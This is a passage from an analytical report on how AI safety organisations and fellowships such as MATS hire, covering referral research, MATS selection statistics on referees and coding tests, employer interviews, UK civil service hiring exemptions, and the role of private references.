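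More careful questions cannot help someone who has no contacts. *The Formation of Job Referral Networks*, a study of a medium-sized town in northern Ethiopia where employers often hire by referral, found that many people were cut off from the local networks that spread job news. In an experiment modelled on the one in Kolkata, the researchers tested whether workers would form links with such people if doing so improved their own chances of a referral. The results broadly supported the idea that people choose contacts strategically. If so, newcomers to AI safety will find it easier to make contacts once they have something to offer, such as a useful piece of software or knowledge of a neighbouring field.

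An organisation's endorsement can substitute for a personal one. Some oDesk workers belong to agencies, which take part of their earnings and appear on their CVs. Pallais and Sands describe research which found that employers were more willing to hire inexperienced workers who belonged to an agency, and paid them more, but that membership mattered less once workers had their own ratings. A selective fellowship might similarly help a new AI safety researcher most before their first job, and less once employers could read their papers.

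### How far the results apply to AI safety research

The experiments mostly measured whether people turned up, did the work and stayed. An AI safety research team also needs people who choose good problems and notice when a result is wrong, which employers cannot measure daily. On oDesk, referrals did not predict the accuracy of submitted work, so they may not predict research ability either.

But AI safety referrers usually know much more about the work. Pallais and Sands deliberately told their referrers almost nothing about the job, so the referrers could not match people to it. A researcher at METR who has written a paper with a candidate knows what the job requires and how that person handles it. Such a recommendation could easily contain more information than any in these studies, but none of the studies tested one like it.

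AI safety referrers may also know most of the serious candidates, whereas each person in the Kolkata and Malawi experiments chose from their own friends, relatives and colleagues. A senior interpretability researcher might have met all five people on a shortlist and be able to say which is strongest, and that comparison is more useful than praise for one friend. But if several employers consult the same researcher, one mistaken opinion could shut a candidate out of every opening in the specialism, while a bad oDesk referral affected one short job.

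When there are few openings, small gains in accuracy matter more, because each poor choice uses up a scarce position. Scarcity also worsens the exclusion of applicants without referrals. The simulated oDesk employer hired half of its applicants but only 9% of those without referrals. If it had hired one in fifty, it might have hired none of them, unless it had some way to identify the best. However, the simulation used unusually informative CVs, which showed what previous employers had paid each worker and how they had rated the work. Someone applying for a first job in AI safety seldom has anything comparable, so a referral would probably add more than 0.6 points.

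All of these experiments took place before applicants could have a language model write their applications. The oDesk CVs would still have been fairly reliable, because the website itself recorded the earnings and ratings. An employer who stops trusting cover letters and written answers without replacing them comes closer to the simulation in which employers see only referrals and no one without a referral gets a job. A supervised work test would prevent that, although the airline experiment suggests that a trial of a few days will miss some of what a referrer knows about a person's persistence.

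The slogan experiment supports hiring former collaborators for work that has to start quickly. But it covered only three short tasks, and two strangers who share an office should learn to work together within weeks. Having worked together before therefore matters much more on a three-month project than in a permanent job.

An employer does not need a closed hiring round to get the largest benefit that Friebel and colleagues found. If supermarket staff stayed because they had a say in hiring, a nine-person AI safety organisation could give its staff the same say in an open round by letting them design the work test or interview the finalists.

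## Selection records from an AI safety fellowship

MATS, a mentoring fellowship for new AI safety researchers, chooses its fellows through a large open round. It tests applicants and asks them for referees, so its records can show how much having a referee in the field helps. MATS (2026) analysed five cohorts of applicants in 31 short reports, which are the most direct public data on contacts and selection in AI safety. A fellowship lasts only a few months, but most of the former fellows who answered MATS's 2025 alumni survey were working in AI safety.

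The analysis is unsigned. It mentions a check by Sanyu, whom MATS's staff page lists as running the application process, so it probably came from the selection team. The technical notes to MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* refer to a CLAUDE.md file, which people use to instruct Anthropic's coding assistant, so an AI model probably did much of the work. Several of the written conclusions contradict the tables beside them, and the tables are safer to rely on.

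Most of the reports concern cohort 10.0, the first in which MATS reviewed all applications centrally. In earlier cohorts, mentors did most or all of the reviewing for their own applicants. The 10.0 fellows started in June 2026, after MATS had finished the analysis, and MATS does not seem to have published anything about their performance since. The evidence on performance therefore comes from earlier cohorts.

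### From 2,203 applicants to 126 offers

Applicants to cohort 10.0 first described their background and motivation, and a language model removed those who clearly fell below a minimum standard. In the second stage, language models scored the remaining applicants' materials against set criteria. On the empirical track, which was by far the largest, research skills made up 50% of this central score, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%. Research skills counted in full if an applicant's experience directly matched the projects they wanted to join, but at only 60% of their value if the experience was distant from those projects.

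In the third stage, applicants applied to particular streams, which are research areas led by one mentor or a small team. The mentor or team reviewed the stream's applicants, often with a work test or an interview, and then listed those they wanted in order of preference. MATS counts an applicant as ranked if they were on at least one stream's list. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers at each stage.

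| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the streams | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got a test, an interview or a ranking from a stream | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by a stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The other 63 ranked applicants went on a waiting list. Rankings are a better measure of mentors' interest in an applicant than offers are, because the number of places limited the offers.

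The reports give conflicting counts of the empirical applicants who reached the third stage. The count is 638 based on the record of each person's furthest stage, and 791 based on everyone with a list of streams they had applied to. MATS used the larger number for most of its statistics on late-stage applicants.

### Referees and the chance of selection

MATS encourages prospective applicants to connect with the alignment community and tells them that the strongest candidates have "credible references". Each applicant could name up to two referees, and mentors could read the references in the third stage. MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* used an AI model to sort the referees by where they worked. Streams ranked 49 of the 250 applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation (19.6%), and 140 of the other 1,953 (7.2%).

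That comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. The 1,953 include 412 people with no referee on record, many of whom had dropped out or failed early. Streams ranked only three of the 412. Without this group, the rate for applicants who had only other kinds of referee rises to 8.9%. Applicants with a referee in AI safety were then slightly more than twice as likely to be ranked, rather than nearly three times as likely.

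A named referee is also not quite the same as a referral, because the mentor may never have heard of the referee, although in a field this small they often will have. Most applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation have presumably done some work in AI safety. Directly relevant experience raises the central score, so part of their advantage probably arose before any mentor saw who their referees were. The raw difference combines the effects of the contact, the experience and what the referee wrote.

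MATS therefore also looked at only the empirical applicants who had reached the third stage. It used the AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well having an AI safety referee predicted whether an applicant was ranked. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen ranked applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one. The AUC for having an AI safety referee was 0.568 (95% interval 0.533 to 0.607), which is slightly better than chance.

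For a yes-or-no signal like this one, the AUC equals 0.5 plus half the difference between the shares of ranked and unranked applicants who have it, so a value of 0.568 means a difference of about 14 percentage points. If few people have such a signal, it can help them a good deal and still have a low AUC. In the full pool, 26% of ranked applicants and 10% of unranked applicants had an AI safety referee, which gives an AUC of 0.58. Even if no unranked applicants had had one, the AUC would have been only 0.63.

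The reason is that 140 of the 189 ranked applicants, about three-quarters, had no referee at an AI safety organisation. An applicant like Ruth, with no contacts in the field, had worse odds than one like Owen, but most of the people mentors wanted were in her position.

Other evidence predicted ranking at least as well. Among late-stage empirical applicants, the central score had an AUC of 0.68 and a coding test had an AUC of 0.61, according to MATS's *A2 — Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*. All the information on referees combined, including their number and types, reached 0.63.

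In MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, the number of kinds of AI safety involvement an applicant listed, such as courses and research programmes, barely predicted whether streams ranked them (AUC 0.525 in the full pool). Agreement with MATS about which AI risks matter most was a better predictor (AUC 0.646). Streams ranked 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth for agreement and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. Agreement might reflect a good understanding of the field, or mentors might prefer people who think as they do. Either way, someone who talks regularly with AI safety researchers will find it easier to give the expected answer.

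### Referees and later performance

If having a referee in AI safety is a sign of ability, fellows who had one should do better research. MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* tested this on 86 fellows in cohort 9.0, the only cohort with data on both referees and performance. Mentors rated each fellow on a roughly ten-point scale for domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission. The 32 fellows with an AI safety referee averaged 7.65, and the other 54 averaged 7.31.

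In the table, the ranking rates come from cohort 10.0 and the ratings from cohort 9.0. The last column is the average rating of fellows with each type of referee minus that of fellows without one.

| Where the referee worked | Ranked, with such a referee | Ranked, without | Fellows rated, with such a referee | Difference in rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organisation | 19.6% | 7.2% | 32 | +0.33 |
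| Government or policy | 12.2% | 8.3% | 5 | −0.15 |
| University, AI or machine learning | 11.3% | 7.1% | 40 | −0.49 |
| University, social science, humanities or policy | 10.3% | 8.4% | 10 | 0.00 |
| AI or machine learning industry | 10.2% | 8.3% | 21 | −0.33 |
| University, other science and engineering | 9.7% | 8.3% | 9 | +0.52 |
| Other industry | 4.4% | 9.2% | 5 | −0.31 |

According to the written conclusions to B4, applicants with government or industry referees were less likely to rank. The table shows this only for referees in industries other than AI. Applicants with referees in government or the AI industry did slightly better than those without them.

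The advantage of 0.33 in ratings could easily be luck. In a typical cohort, about 30% of fellows average 8 or more, which suggests that the ratings have a standard deviation of a little over 1. If so, two groups of 32 and 54 equally good fellows would differ by this much about one time in five. Among the bigger groups, the largest gap is for fellows with academic referees in AI and machine learning, who had lower ratings. In a different cohort, applicants with such referees were more likely to be selected. The gap in ratings is less likely to be chance, but one result of this size among seven comparisons would not be surprising.

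MATS also checked whether the type of referee helped predict mentors' ratings beyond what its reviewers' scores predicted. It had scores for 59 of the fellows, covering research independence, publications, technical ability and motivation to work on AI safety. Those scores explained 18.3% of the variation in mentors' ratings, and the figure was still 18.3% when MATS added whether a fellow had an AI safety referee. This resembles the oDesk simulation, in which an employer who had already read the CVs gained almost nothing by also checking for referrals.

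This is weaker evidence against references than it may appear. The reviewers may have read them, in which case their scores would already reflect some of what the referees knew. MATS also recorded only where a referee worked, so its data can't distinguish a lukewarm letter from an enthusiastic one, or a careful referee from one who praises everybody. In the worked example about Owen, the employer knew how accurate the referee was, and no one has tested that situation with MATS data.

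Nothing else in the applications reliably predicted ratings either. MATS found that all the features it had recorded, taken together, explained 8% of the variation in ratings in cohort 7.0, 34% in 8.0 and 26% in 9.0, with 55 to 67 fellows in each calculation. Much of a fellow's rating probably depends on the project and on how well they get on with the mentor, which no reference or test could reveal in advance.

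Central review may have reduced the weight of contacts. In cohort 9.0, 37% of the rated fellows had an AI safety referee, compared with 26% of ranked applicants in 10.0. But MATS has not published the share among all 9.0 applicants, and the pool grew by about 70% between the two cohorts, so it may have included a larger share of newcomers without contacts. The change did not visibly affect outcomes by gender. In MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, 7.0% of women and 8.3% of men passed the mentors' bar in cohort 10.0, compared with 10.2% and 9.3% in the previous cohort, differences within the margin of error.

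### Second routes and second attempts

Some people reached the streams without passing the central screen. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, runs his own selection process alongside MATS's, and 23 people he had trained also applied to cohort 10.0 in the usual way. According to MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, nine of them passed the central screen, and streams ranked five of those. Streams also ranked eight of the 14 who failed it. They ranked none of the 892 other empirical applicants who failed the screen and did not get through by a special route.

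The zero means less than it appears to, because streams seldom saw people who had failed the screen and contacted only 11 of the 892. It would be more informative to know how many of the 892 a mentor would have wanted after a careful review. The comparison within Nanda's group is also informative, though the numbers are tiny. His trainees had the same chance of a ranking, a little under 60%, whether or not they passed the central screen.

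The 14 averaged 2.12 on the central score's four-point scale, compared with 1.78 for the other rejected applicants and 2.46 for all late-stage empirical applicants. MATS concluded that the score had correctly placed them below the bar, but their scores were middling, and some applicants who advanced through the normal process had far lower scores.

None of this is evidence of favouritism. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* attributes the rankings mostly to Nanda's separate process, although A4 does not establish which streams ranked whom. Someone who has trained a person has probably seen them work, and may know things that a model cannot extract from a CV. The eight cases show that there was another way into the fellowship. How fair that route was depends on how people became trainees, which the analysis leaves out.

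MATS also created a second route that required no contacts. It passed 14 applicants to the streams because they had scored in the top tenth on the coding test, although their scores were too low to pass the central screen. Streams ranked five of them (36%, with a 95% interval from 16% to 61%), but none of the 14 lowest scorers who had got through normally. A language model also recommended low-scoring applicants to particular streams, but streams ranked a smaller share of these, 13 of 118, excluding those it matched only with Nanda. The central screen evidently missed people whom mentors wanted, and a test score could identify some of them, as a personal connection could.

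People who had applied to an earlier cohort also did better. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that streams ranked 86 of 567 returning applicants (15.2%) and 102 of 1,633 first-time applicants (6.2%). Among late-stage empirical applicants, streams ranked 25.9% of returning applicants and 14.6% of first-time applicants, although the two groups had nearly the same average central score (2.51 and 2.44). According to the written summary, most of the overall gap came from the earlier stages and streams did not treat the two groups very differently, but the table does not support that.

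Mentors may have remembered some returning applicants from the previous round, which would give those applicants a small reputational advantage. But returning applicants may also have improved since then, or learned what streams look for in an essay. There is probably also a selection effect, because people who came close the first time have more reason to try again. On the application form, MATS asked only whether someone had applied before, so it cannot tell how close they came.

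Mentors used criteria that the central score did not include. MATS's *D2 — How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compared the score with each stream's order of preference. The correlations ranged from −0.60, where a stream tended to prefer its lower-scoring candidates, to +0.88. Most of the 25 streams ranked ten people or fewer, so some of this spread is due to chance. The rest could reflect specialised needs, personal knowledge of the applicants, or inconsistent judgement.

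### Why a coding test looked useless among people who passed it

A coding test is about as formal as a signal can be, since the score does not depend on whom the applicant knows. MATS used the same commercial test from CodeSignal in cohorts 7.0 to 9.0. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compared the test scores with admission and then with mentors' ratings. A correlation of 0 in the last column would mean that fellows with high test scores got the same ratings, on average, as those with low ones.

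| Cohort | AUC for predicting admission | Fellows with ratings | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 |
| 8.0 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 |
| 9.0 | 0.78 | 71 | +0.02 |

The average of the three correlations, weighted by sample size, is about −0.09, with a margin of error of about 0.14. The test helped determine who got in but did not predict which fellows their mentors would rate highly. MATS recommended dropping it or giving it less weight. The next round still included a coding test, but of a different kind. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, a mathematics graduate describes getting a place with OpenAI's safety team despite what seemed to be one of the lower scores.

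The data do not prove that coding ability is irrelevant, because MATS could rate only the people it admitted. Statisticians call this problem range restriction, and a small example shows how severe it can be. Suppose 900 people apply. Each scores 1, 2 or 3 on a coding test and 1, 2 or 3 on an essay, with 100 people in each of the nine combinations. Suppose also that each person's performance as a fellow would equal the sum of the two scores. Across all applicants, the average performance would be 5 for those who scored 3 on the test and 4 for those who scored 2, so one more point on the test goes with one more point of performance.

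Suppose the programme admits only people whose total is at least 5. Everyone it admits with a 2 on the test must have a 3 on the essay, so they all perform at 5. Those with a 3 on the test have either a 2 or a 3 on the essay, and average 5.5. The apparent value of the test has halved. If the 100 people with top marks on both then take jobs elsewhere, every remaining fellow performs at 5, and the test appears worthless. But it still matters as much as the essay, and the next cohort would perform worse if the programme stopped using it.

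Something similar may have happened at MATS, where people with weak coding scores usually needed other strengths to get in. The data show only that, among the people admitted, those who coded better did not get better ratings, which is a narrower conclusion than the one MATS drew.

The central score also looks weaker in a selected group. Its AUC for predicting ranking was 0.82 among all empirical applicants but 0.68 among those who had reached the streams. The first figure overstates how well the score predicts ranking, because the score itself largely decided who could be ranked, while the second understates it because most of the weakest applicants had already gone.

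The reasoning about referrals in company records also applies to referees. Fellows who got in without an AI safety referee may have had other strengths that made up for it, so range restriction could make the 0.33 difference in ratings too small.

### Whether mentors' ratings are a fair measure

Other problems could make that difference too large. Mentors read applicants' references before choosing fellows, so a mentor who has read praise from a respected colleague may expect good work and judge the fellow's work more favorably as a result. Mentors and referees in AI safety also belong to the same small community. If both prefer people with a certain manner or set of opinions, a referee's approval will predict a mentor's approval even when neither is related to the quality of the research. Employers often ask mentors about former fellows, so such a bias could also affect who gets hired.

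The ratings themselves add to this problem, because two of the four scales are knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission, and someone who has already worked at an AI safety organisation will naturally do well on both. MATS did not report whether fellows with AI safety referees were also better at research execution, and it might not have been able to tell. In MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single factor accounted for 60% to 69% of the variation across the four scales, depending on the cohort. MATS interprets this as a halo effect, in which a mentor's general impression of a fellow influences every rating, though good researchers may also really be strong on all four scales.

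Mentors' ratings of fellows correlate only weakly with the scores that reviewers separately give the research plans fellows write during the programme. MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* found correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three successive cohorts. Mentors may still be right about their fellows, since a good plan is not the same thing as good research. But if two informed groups hardly agree on who did well, a difference of a third of a point on one group's scale is weak evidence of a difference in performance.

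An assessment by people who do not know the applicant would be a better measure, and MATS already has access to one. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly run a stream that sets applicants a five-hour research-engineering task, which 87 people completed in cohort 10.0. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found that neither the central score (a correlation of 0.05) nor the coding test (0.15) clearly predicted the results, though everyone who took the task had already passed several stages of selection. MATS did not compare the results of people with and without AI safety referees, but it already has the data to do so. That comparison would be much closer than mentors' ratings to a blind test of whether such referees identify better researchers.

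## What employers say about how they hire

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the staff they needed and how they selected them. MATS chose organisations from across the field as it understood it, including AI companies, non-profits, think tanks, funders and government bodies. Most interviews were about technical research, so the conclusions about governance jobs come from fewer conversations.

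John Teichman, who conducted the interviews, concluded that the strongest hiring signal is direct experience of working with a candidate, backed by a calibrated reference (a judgement from someone whose standards the employer already knows). Employers found this evidence far more informative than credentials, interviews or even publications. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

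Teichman calls the report a synthesis of impressions and does not say how many interviewees held each view. MATS also has an interest in the result, since its mentors are well placed to write the references that employers want. Employers may also trust evidence that does not predict good work, and MATS's own selection records do not rule this out.

### From scarce supervisors to familiar people

Teichman traces employers' caution in hiring to a shortage of senior researchers. Each can supervise only a few juniors well, so an organisation with money for ten more juniors may have nobody to train them. It therefore looks for people who can work almost alone from the start. A recruit who needs more help than expected takes up time the organisation cannot spare, so employers become very wary of hiring mistakes and prefer people whose work they or their trusted colleagues have seen.

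Raising the bar in this way hurts outsiders more than insiders. Suppose the employer in the earlier worked example raises its bar from 1 to 1.5. For candidates whose true ability is 2, the chance of passing falls from 50% to 16% for an outsider judged by interview, and from 93% to 60% for an insider judged by a trusted reference. The insider goes from being about twice as likely to pass as the outsider to nearly four times as likely.

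*New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven organisation leaders and recruitment specialists. It too includes accounts of employers who would rather leave a job empty than risk hiring the wrong person. The reason does not seem to be a lack of plausible applicants. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post, and one hiring manager said that at least 20 people in each round usually looked good enough to advance.

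Not every employer is short of supervisors. Teichman found some large organisations that had the capacity to take on more people but could not get internal approval for new posts. Elsewhere, AI may make the shortage worse. Interviewees said that senior engineers notice when an AI agent writes badly designed code, while juniors often accept it. Employers expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. If they do hire fewer juniors, fewer people will get the experience needed to become supervisors.

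### Other surveys of employers

BlueDot, a non-profit that runs AI safety courses, talked to more than ten hiring managers at organisations with fewer than 50 staff. *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that these managers, too, wanted people who could work independently and contribute at once. But they would accept a strong track record from another field if the person had thought seriously about AI risk and could explain why the work mattered to them. BlueDot's summary does not mention referrals.

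MATS and BlueDot each found that employers value the kind of programme it runs. Teichman wrote that fellowships are crucial hiring pipelines, and BlueDot wrote that employers see its free 30-hour course as a strong sign of motivation. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) gives both findings some independent support. 80,000 Hours asked 38 leaders of AI safety organisations how people could prepare for a job, and the leaders mentioned BlueDot's courses most often and MATS third most often.

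The 38 leaders also strongly urged job seekers to publish research, blog posts, videos or software so that employers can see what they can do. Several leaders thought that one to three years of relevant experience plus a course or fellowship could be enough for jobs outside technical research. All three sets of employers want evidence of real work, but only MATS's interviewees put so much weight on a trusted colleague having seen it first-hand.

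### How many jobs employers never advertise

Nobody seems to have counted the AI safety jobs that employers fill without an open hiring round. One person who helps professionals move into the field guessed that the share could be as high as 30% to 50% of paid roles. That guess includes people who raise money for their own projects, whose roles no employer could have advertised. A commenter put the share at over 80% for senior hires and about 20% for junior ones. Both people were giving impressions and cited no records.

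The two guesses are compatible if senior people make up between a sixth and a half of all hires. The guesses are harder to reconcile with the jobs employers do advertise. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) found 69 open roles at eight organisations on 17 June 2026. Of these, 46% had an explicitly senior title and only 6% were open to people early in their careers.

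Suppose 100 advertisements have the same mix, with 46 for senior jobs and 54 for others. If employers advertise 20% of senior jobs and 80% of the rest, there would be 230 senior jobs and about 68 others. Over three-quarters of all jobs would be senior, and about two-thirds of all jobs would never be advertised, well above the guess of 30% to 50%. Eight organisations are a small sample, and a count taken on one day over-represents jobs that take a long time to fill, as senior jobs may. Still, 80% is probably too high an estimate for the share of senior jobs that aren't advertised, unless the commenter was thinking only of very senior people.

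The evidence for the direction of the difference is better than the evidence for its size. Employers often tell 80,000 Hours that they would love to hire people with decades of experience, yet its job board lists relatively few jobs for them. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) suggests that employers may not often advertise these jobs. A few large employers could settle the matter by publishing how many of last year's recruits applied through an advertisement, and how many of those the hiring team already knew.

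### Routes that bypass an open round

The simplest route is an invited shortlist like the one that got Owen his job, though some employers also search directories of people interested in the field. The employer saves time because it assesses fewer people, but the tests and interviews can be as demanding for each candidate as in an open round.

Other people get hired after doing small pieces of work for an employer. Someone meets an employer at a conference, takes on a short contract, and gets a permanent job once the employer has seen the results. Volunteering can also lead to a job this way. The employer risks little because it can let the arrangement end, but even volunteers take up supervisors' time. One experienced professional in *New talent is coming to AI safety* offered to volunteer and still met high barriers.

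Fellowships let employers observe a candidate for much longer, but Teichman's interviewees said that a three-month project is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who needs close supervision to do well. Some employers instead wanted a four-week trial used only for hiring, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people. For a candidate whom nobody in the field knows, the short trial is probably the more useful reform, because it could replace the missing reference. Trials can also correct a misleading CV. One organisation found that applicants with impressive operations experience did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obviously relevant background excelled.

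AI companies also fill safety jobs by moving their own staff. Teichman distinguishes safety research at these companies from implementation, which means building safety measures into products without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. Companies rely heavily on their existing engineers for implementation, because those engineers know the internal systems, which outsiders can't practise on. An experienced software engineer who wants to do this work may therefore do better to join the company in an ordinary engineering job and transfer later. Former fellows have a better chance at the research jobs, especially if they have a specialism such as evaluating language models.

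### Technical, operations and policy jobs

Contacts matter more for some kinds of research than for others. In early 2024, MATS staff held 31 interviews for an earlier study of the same kind, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues). It reported that employers can recognise good experimenters by their papers, code and test results, but that people who come up with new research directions are much harder to identify. The reliable method interviewees most widely agreed on was for several experts to talk with the person at length, usually over weeks, which requires the person to already have access to those experts.

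In 2024, few organisations wanted more people of the second kind. By late 2025, most of the technical organisations that Teichman interviewed expected such people to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experiments. If that happens, and employers find no better way to identify original thinkers, personal contact will become more important in technical hiring.

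There is less evidence about operations and management jobs. In a small set of interviews with people who run AI safety organisations, four said they most often found such staff through personal connections, and nearly all the others implied the same. But the interviewees gave more weight to a practical work test than to any other evidence about an operations candidate. Employers may therefore use connections to decide whom to consider, then choose among those candidates mainly by their test results.

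In policy work, contacts are partly a qualification for the job. BlueDot's employers wanted a policy lead who would know how to get a proposal to the right officials. Teichman's interviewees said that many technically strong candidates do not understand how government institutions work, and that people learn this mainly through placements and mentoring inside government. Policy employers also want people who can build relationships across party lines. An experienced civil servant may have all of this without knowing anyone in AI safety.

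People with scarce skills ought to need fewer introductions than most, because employers have trouble finding them. The leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey listed people with policy experience among the hardest to find, along with great chiefs of staff, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know the field. But the same leaders advised job seekers to attend events and get to know people, above all in Washington, so people with scarce skills may still go unnoticed if they don't.

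### What the AI companies tell applicants

The three leading AI companies describe a more formal process than Teichman's interviewees did. OpenAI's *Interview guide* says the company is "not credential-driven". Applicants submit a CV, have an introductory call, complete one or more skills assessments, and then usually spend four to six hours in final interviews with four to six people. Recruiters may ask for references only at the end, when the company is deciding.

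Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world* tells applicants to put independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source code at the top of their CVs. About half of Anthropic's technical staff had no earlier experience of machine learning, and about half have doctorates. The company therefore hires people without the standard background, but the figures don't show how it found them. They also cover all technical staff, not just those working on safety.

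Google DeepMind is the only one of the three whose guide explains how referrals work. Applicants may ask someone they know at the company to refer them, but only if that person can vouch for their work and their commitment to the company's mission. Staff may not refer strangers who contact them online. An acquaintance who doesn't know the applicant's work can still pass on news of a vacancy, as in Granovetter's theory, but can't refer them. Google DeepMind also promises that interviewers will assess everyone against clearly defined criteria.

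These pages describe what happens to people who apply, but don't show how often a team already has somebody in mind. They suggest that living far from a hub is less of an obstacle to passing the interviews than to taking the job. All three companies interview mainly by video, but most of Anthropic's staff live in the Bay Area, and Google DeepMind expects most people in the office three days a week. Distance becomes a problem much earlier at smaller organisations that ask applicants to work in person for several days.

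### Open competition in the British civil service

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looks like the clearest exception to hiring through networks, because the law requires the civil service to recruit "on merit on the basis of fair and open competition". The head of the Civil Service Commission, which regulates this recruitment, reminded departments of the rule in a letter (Stuart, 2024). The same law lets the Commission exempt some appointments.

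AISI has used that power. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) reports that the institute approached the Commission in 2024, saying that the specialists it needed expected to start work about a week after applying. The Commission responded with "class approvals", which let a department make several exceptional appointments under agreed conditions without seeking permission for each one. In return, the institute had to put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews and report whom it appointed. The Commission later raised the number of exceptions allowed and extended the approach to other organisations.

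The expectation of a one-week process is surprising, since Google DeepMind tells applicants to allow four to ten weeks. It may be accurate for the few people every company wants to hire, who are also the most likely to have a reputation already.

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 AISI appointments that the institute reported between April and October 2025, all for 24 months. They include the heads of testing and alignment, the chief information security officer and several engineers, because the list covers anyone whose salary reaches the threshold, whatever their grade. It leaves out names withheld for confidentiality. DSIT, the institute's parent department, said in its *Response* to a question about such appointments that many of its recent ones were AISI technical staff.

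An exempted appointment may still have been advertised, and the list does not record how the institute found these 15 people. AISI runs public recruitment rounds, and its *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* describes a standard process for technical applicants, with a CV, a short statement, one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews. But the civil service rules alone do not guarantee that everyone had a chance to compete for a given technical job.

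Government rules can also make location and nationality matter, regardless of a candidate's contacts. AISI can sponsor visas for technical staff of almost any nationality, but non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules. Some jobs also need security vetting, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK, or at least ten for the highest level.

### Managers who look beyond people they know

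Some people who hire in AI safety think ability matters much more than contacts. The founder of one research organisation failed to get several AI safety jobs in 2022, then conducted 70 to 100 interviews for his own organisation the following year. He came to see hiring as mostly meritocratic. He found that a good interviewer could quickly discover the limits of a candidate's expertise. When he learned who had got the jobs he had missed, he agreed that they were better suited. He advised applicants to do projects similar to the work they wanted and not to worry about lacking a large network.

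His experience is good evidence that employers choose sensibly among the people they interview, but weaker evidence about everyone else. The community was small, so he often knew the successful candidates, but he could not compare them with able people who never reached an interview. He also said that organisations had approached him about jobs because of his blog posts, so his reputation helped him before any formal assessment.

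A mentor who gives applicants a ten-hour task reports learning far more from it than from their CVs, and accepts many people with mediocre CVs. A hiring manager at a small governance organisation set out to recruit more widely because he thought the field hired too many insiders. He wanted applicants to take the risks of AI seriously, but did not mind whether they knew the community's jargon or its prominent people.

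In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, five people involved in hiring described screening for values by asking about the events candidates had attended, the programmes they had joined and the vocabulary they used. These questions could favour a less committed candidate with friends in Berkeley over someone who has worried about AI for years in a city with no AI safety group.

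## Vouching, private references and community reputation

The events someone has attended are a crude guide to their values, and many employers would rather ask a person who knows them. A vouch is a personal assurance that someone is competent or trustworthy, and the person giving it puts their own reputation at stake. It may come from a referee the candidate named, or through a backchannel reference, where the employer privately asks for the opinion of someone the candidate did not name.

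### What a CV leaves out

A CV and a work test can show that an engineer writes good code, but they reveal little about whether she keeps secrets, admits mistakes, behaves well under pressure or cares about the purpose of the work. A team may waste time fixing a mediocre programmer's code, but it can't undo a leak. Someone who tests an unreleased model may learn how to get around its safeguards, someone who finds a security weakness has to keep quiet until there is a fix, and a policy adviser may read drafts of policies that a government has not announced. Agreement with the mission matters because nobody can check everything a researcher does, and a researcher who doubts that a danger is real may stop looking for it as soon as the first tests come back clean.

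Serious lapses are rare, so short assessments usually miss them. Suppose a careless employee leaks something confidential once every two years on average, at random times. A one-week trial would pass without a leak 99% of the time, a three-month fellowship 88% of the time, and three years of employment only 22% of the time. A colleague of three years will therefore probably know about the problem, if people noticed the leaks.

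### Why an employer might believe a vouch

A referee who oversells a friend risks being believed less next time, as in Coleman's closed networks, but only if the employer connects the poor recruit with the referee. Reputation can even encourage exaggeration. Refapp's *New research* describes experiments with more than 1,700 managers in the US and UK, who rated employees more highly in an online reference check than in a private assessment. Refapp sells reference-checking software, and one of its researchers co-wrote the study. The study attributes the inflated ratings to "vicarious self-promotion", meaning that managers look good when their staff do.

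An employer who knows the referee can correct for this. One hiring manager with over ten years' experience in effective altruism organisations looks for referees who have worked with both the manager and the applicant. The manager then knows how good the referee is at the skill in question and how effusive they usually are. Mild praise from a severe critic may be a better sign than high praise from someone who gives it freely.

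People also share criticism more readily in private. Lado (2012), in *Chequeos de Referencias, Habilidad Mental General y Experiencia*, reviews research which found that referees are more positive when they know the candidate can read what they write. Candidates also choose their own referees, and naturally pick people who like them. A private call to a former colleague avoids both problems.

The same hiring manager has compared how different sectors use references. Large companies and local governments often confirm only job titles and dates, which prevents disputes and stops managers from using a bad reference as a threat. Academics write long letters that compare a student with others they have taught. Some start-up founders talk to as many of a candidate's acquaintances as they can. The manager suggests that these practices differ because a big organisation can survive one mediocre recruit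 more easily than a start-up can, and because referees in a small specialism tell the truth, knowing they will have to work together again. Most AI safety organisations are small and specialised, so both reasons favour the start-up approach.

### How well references predict performance

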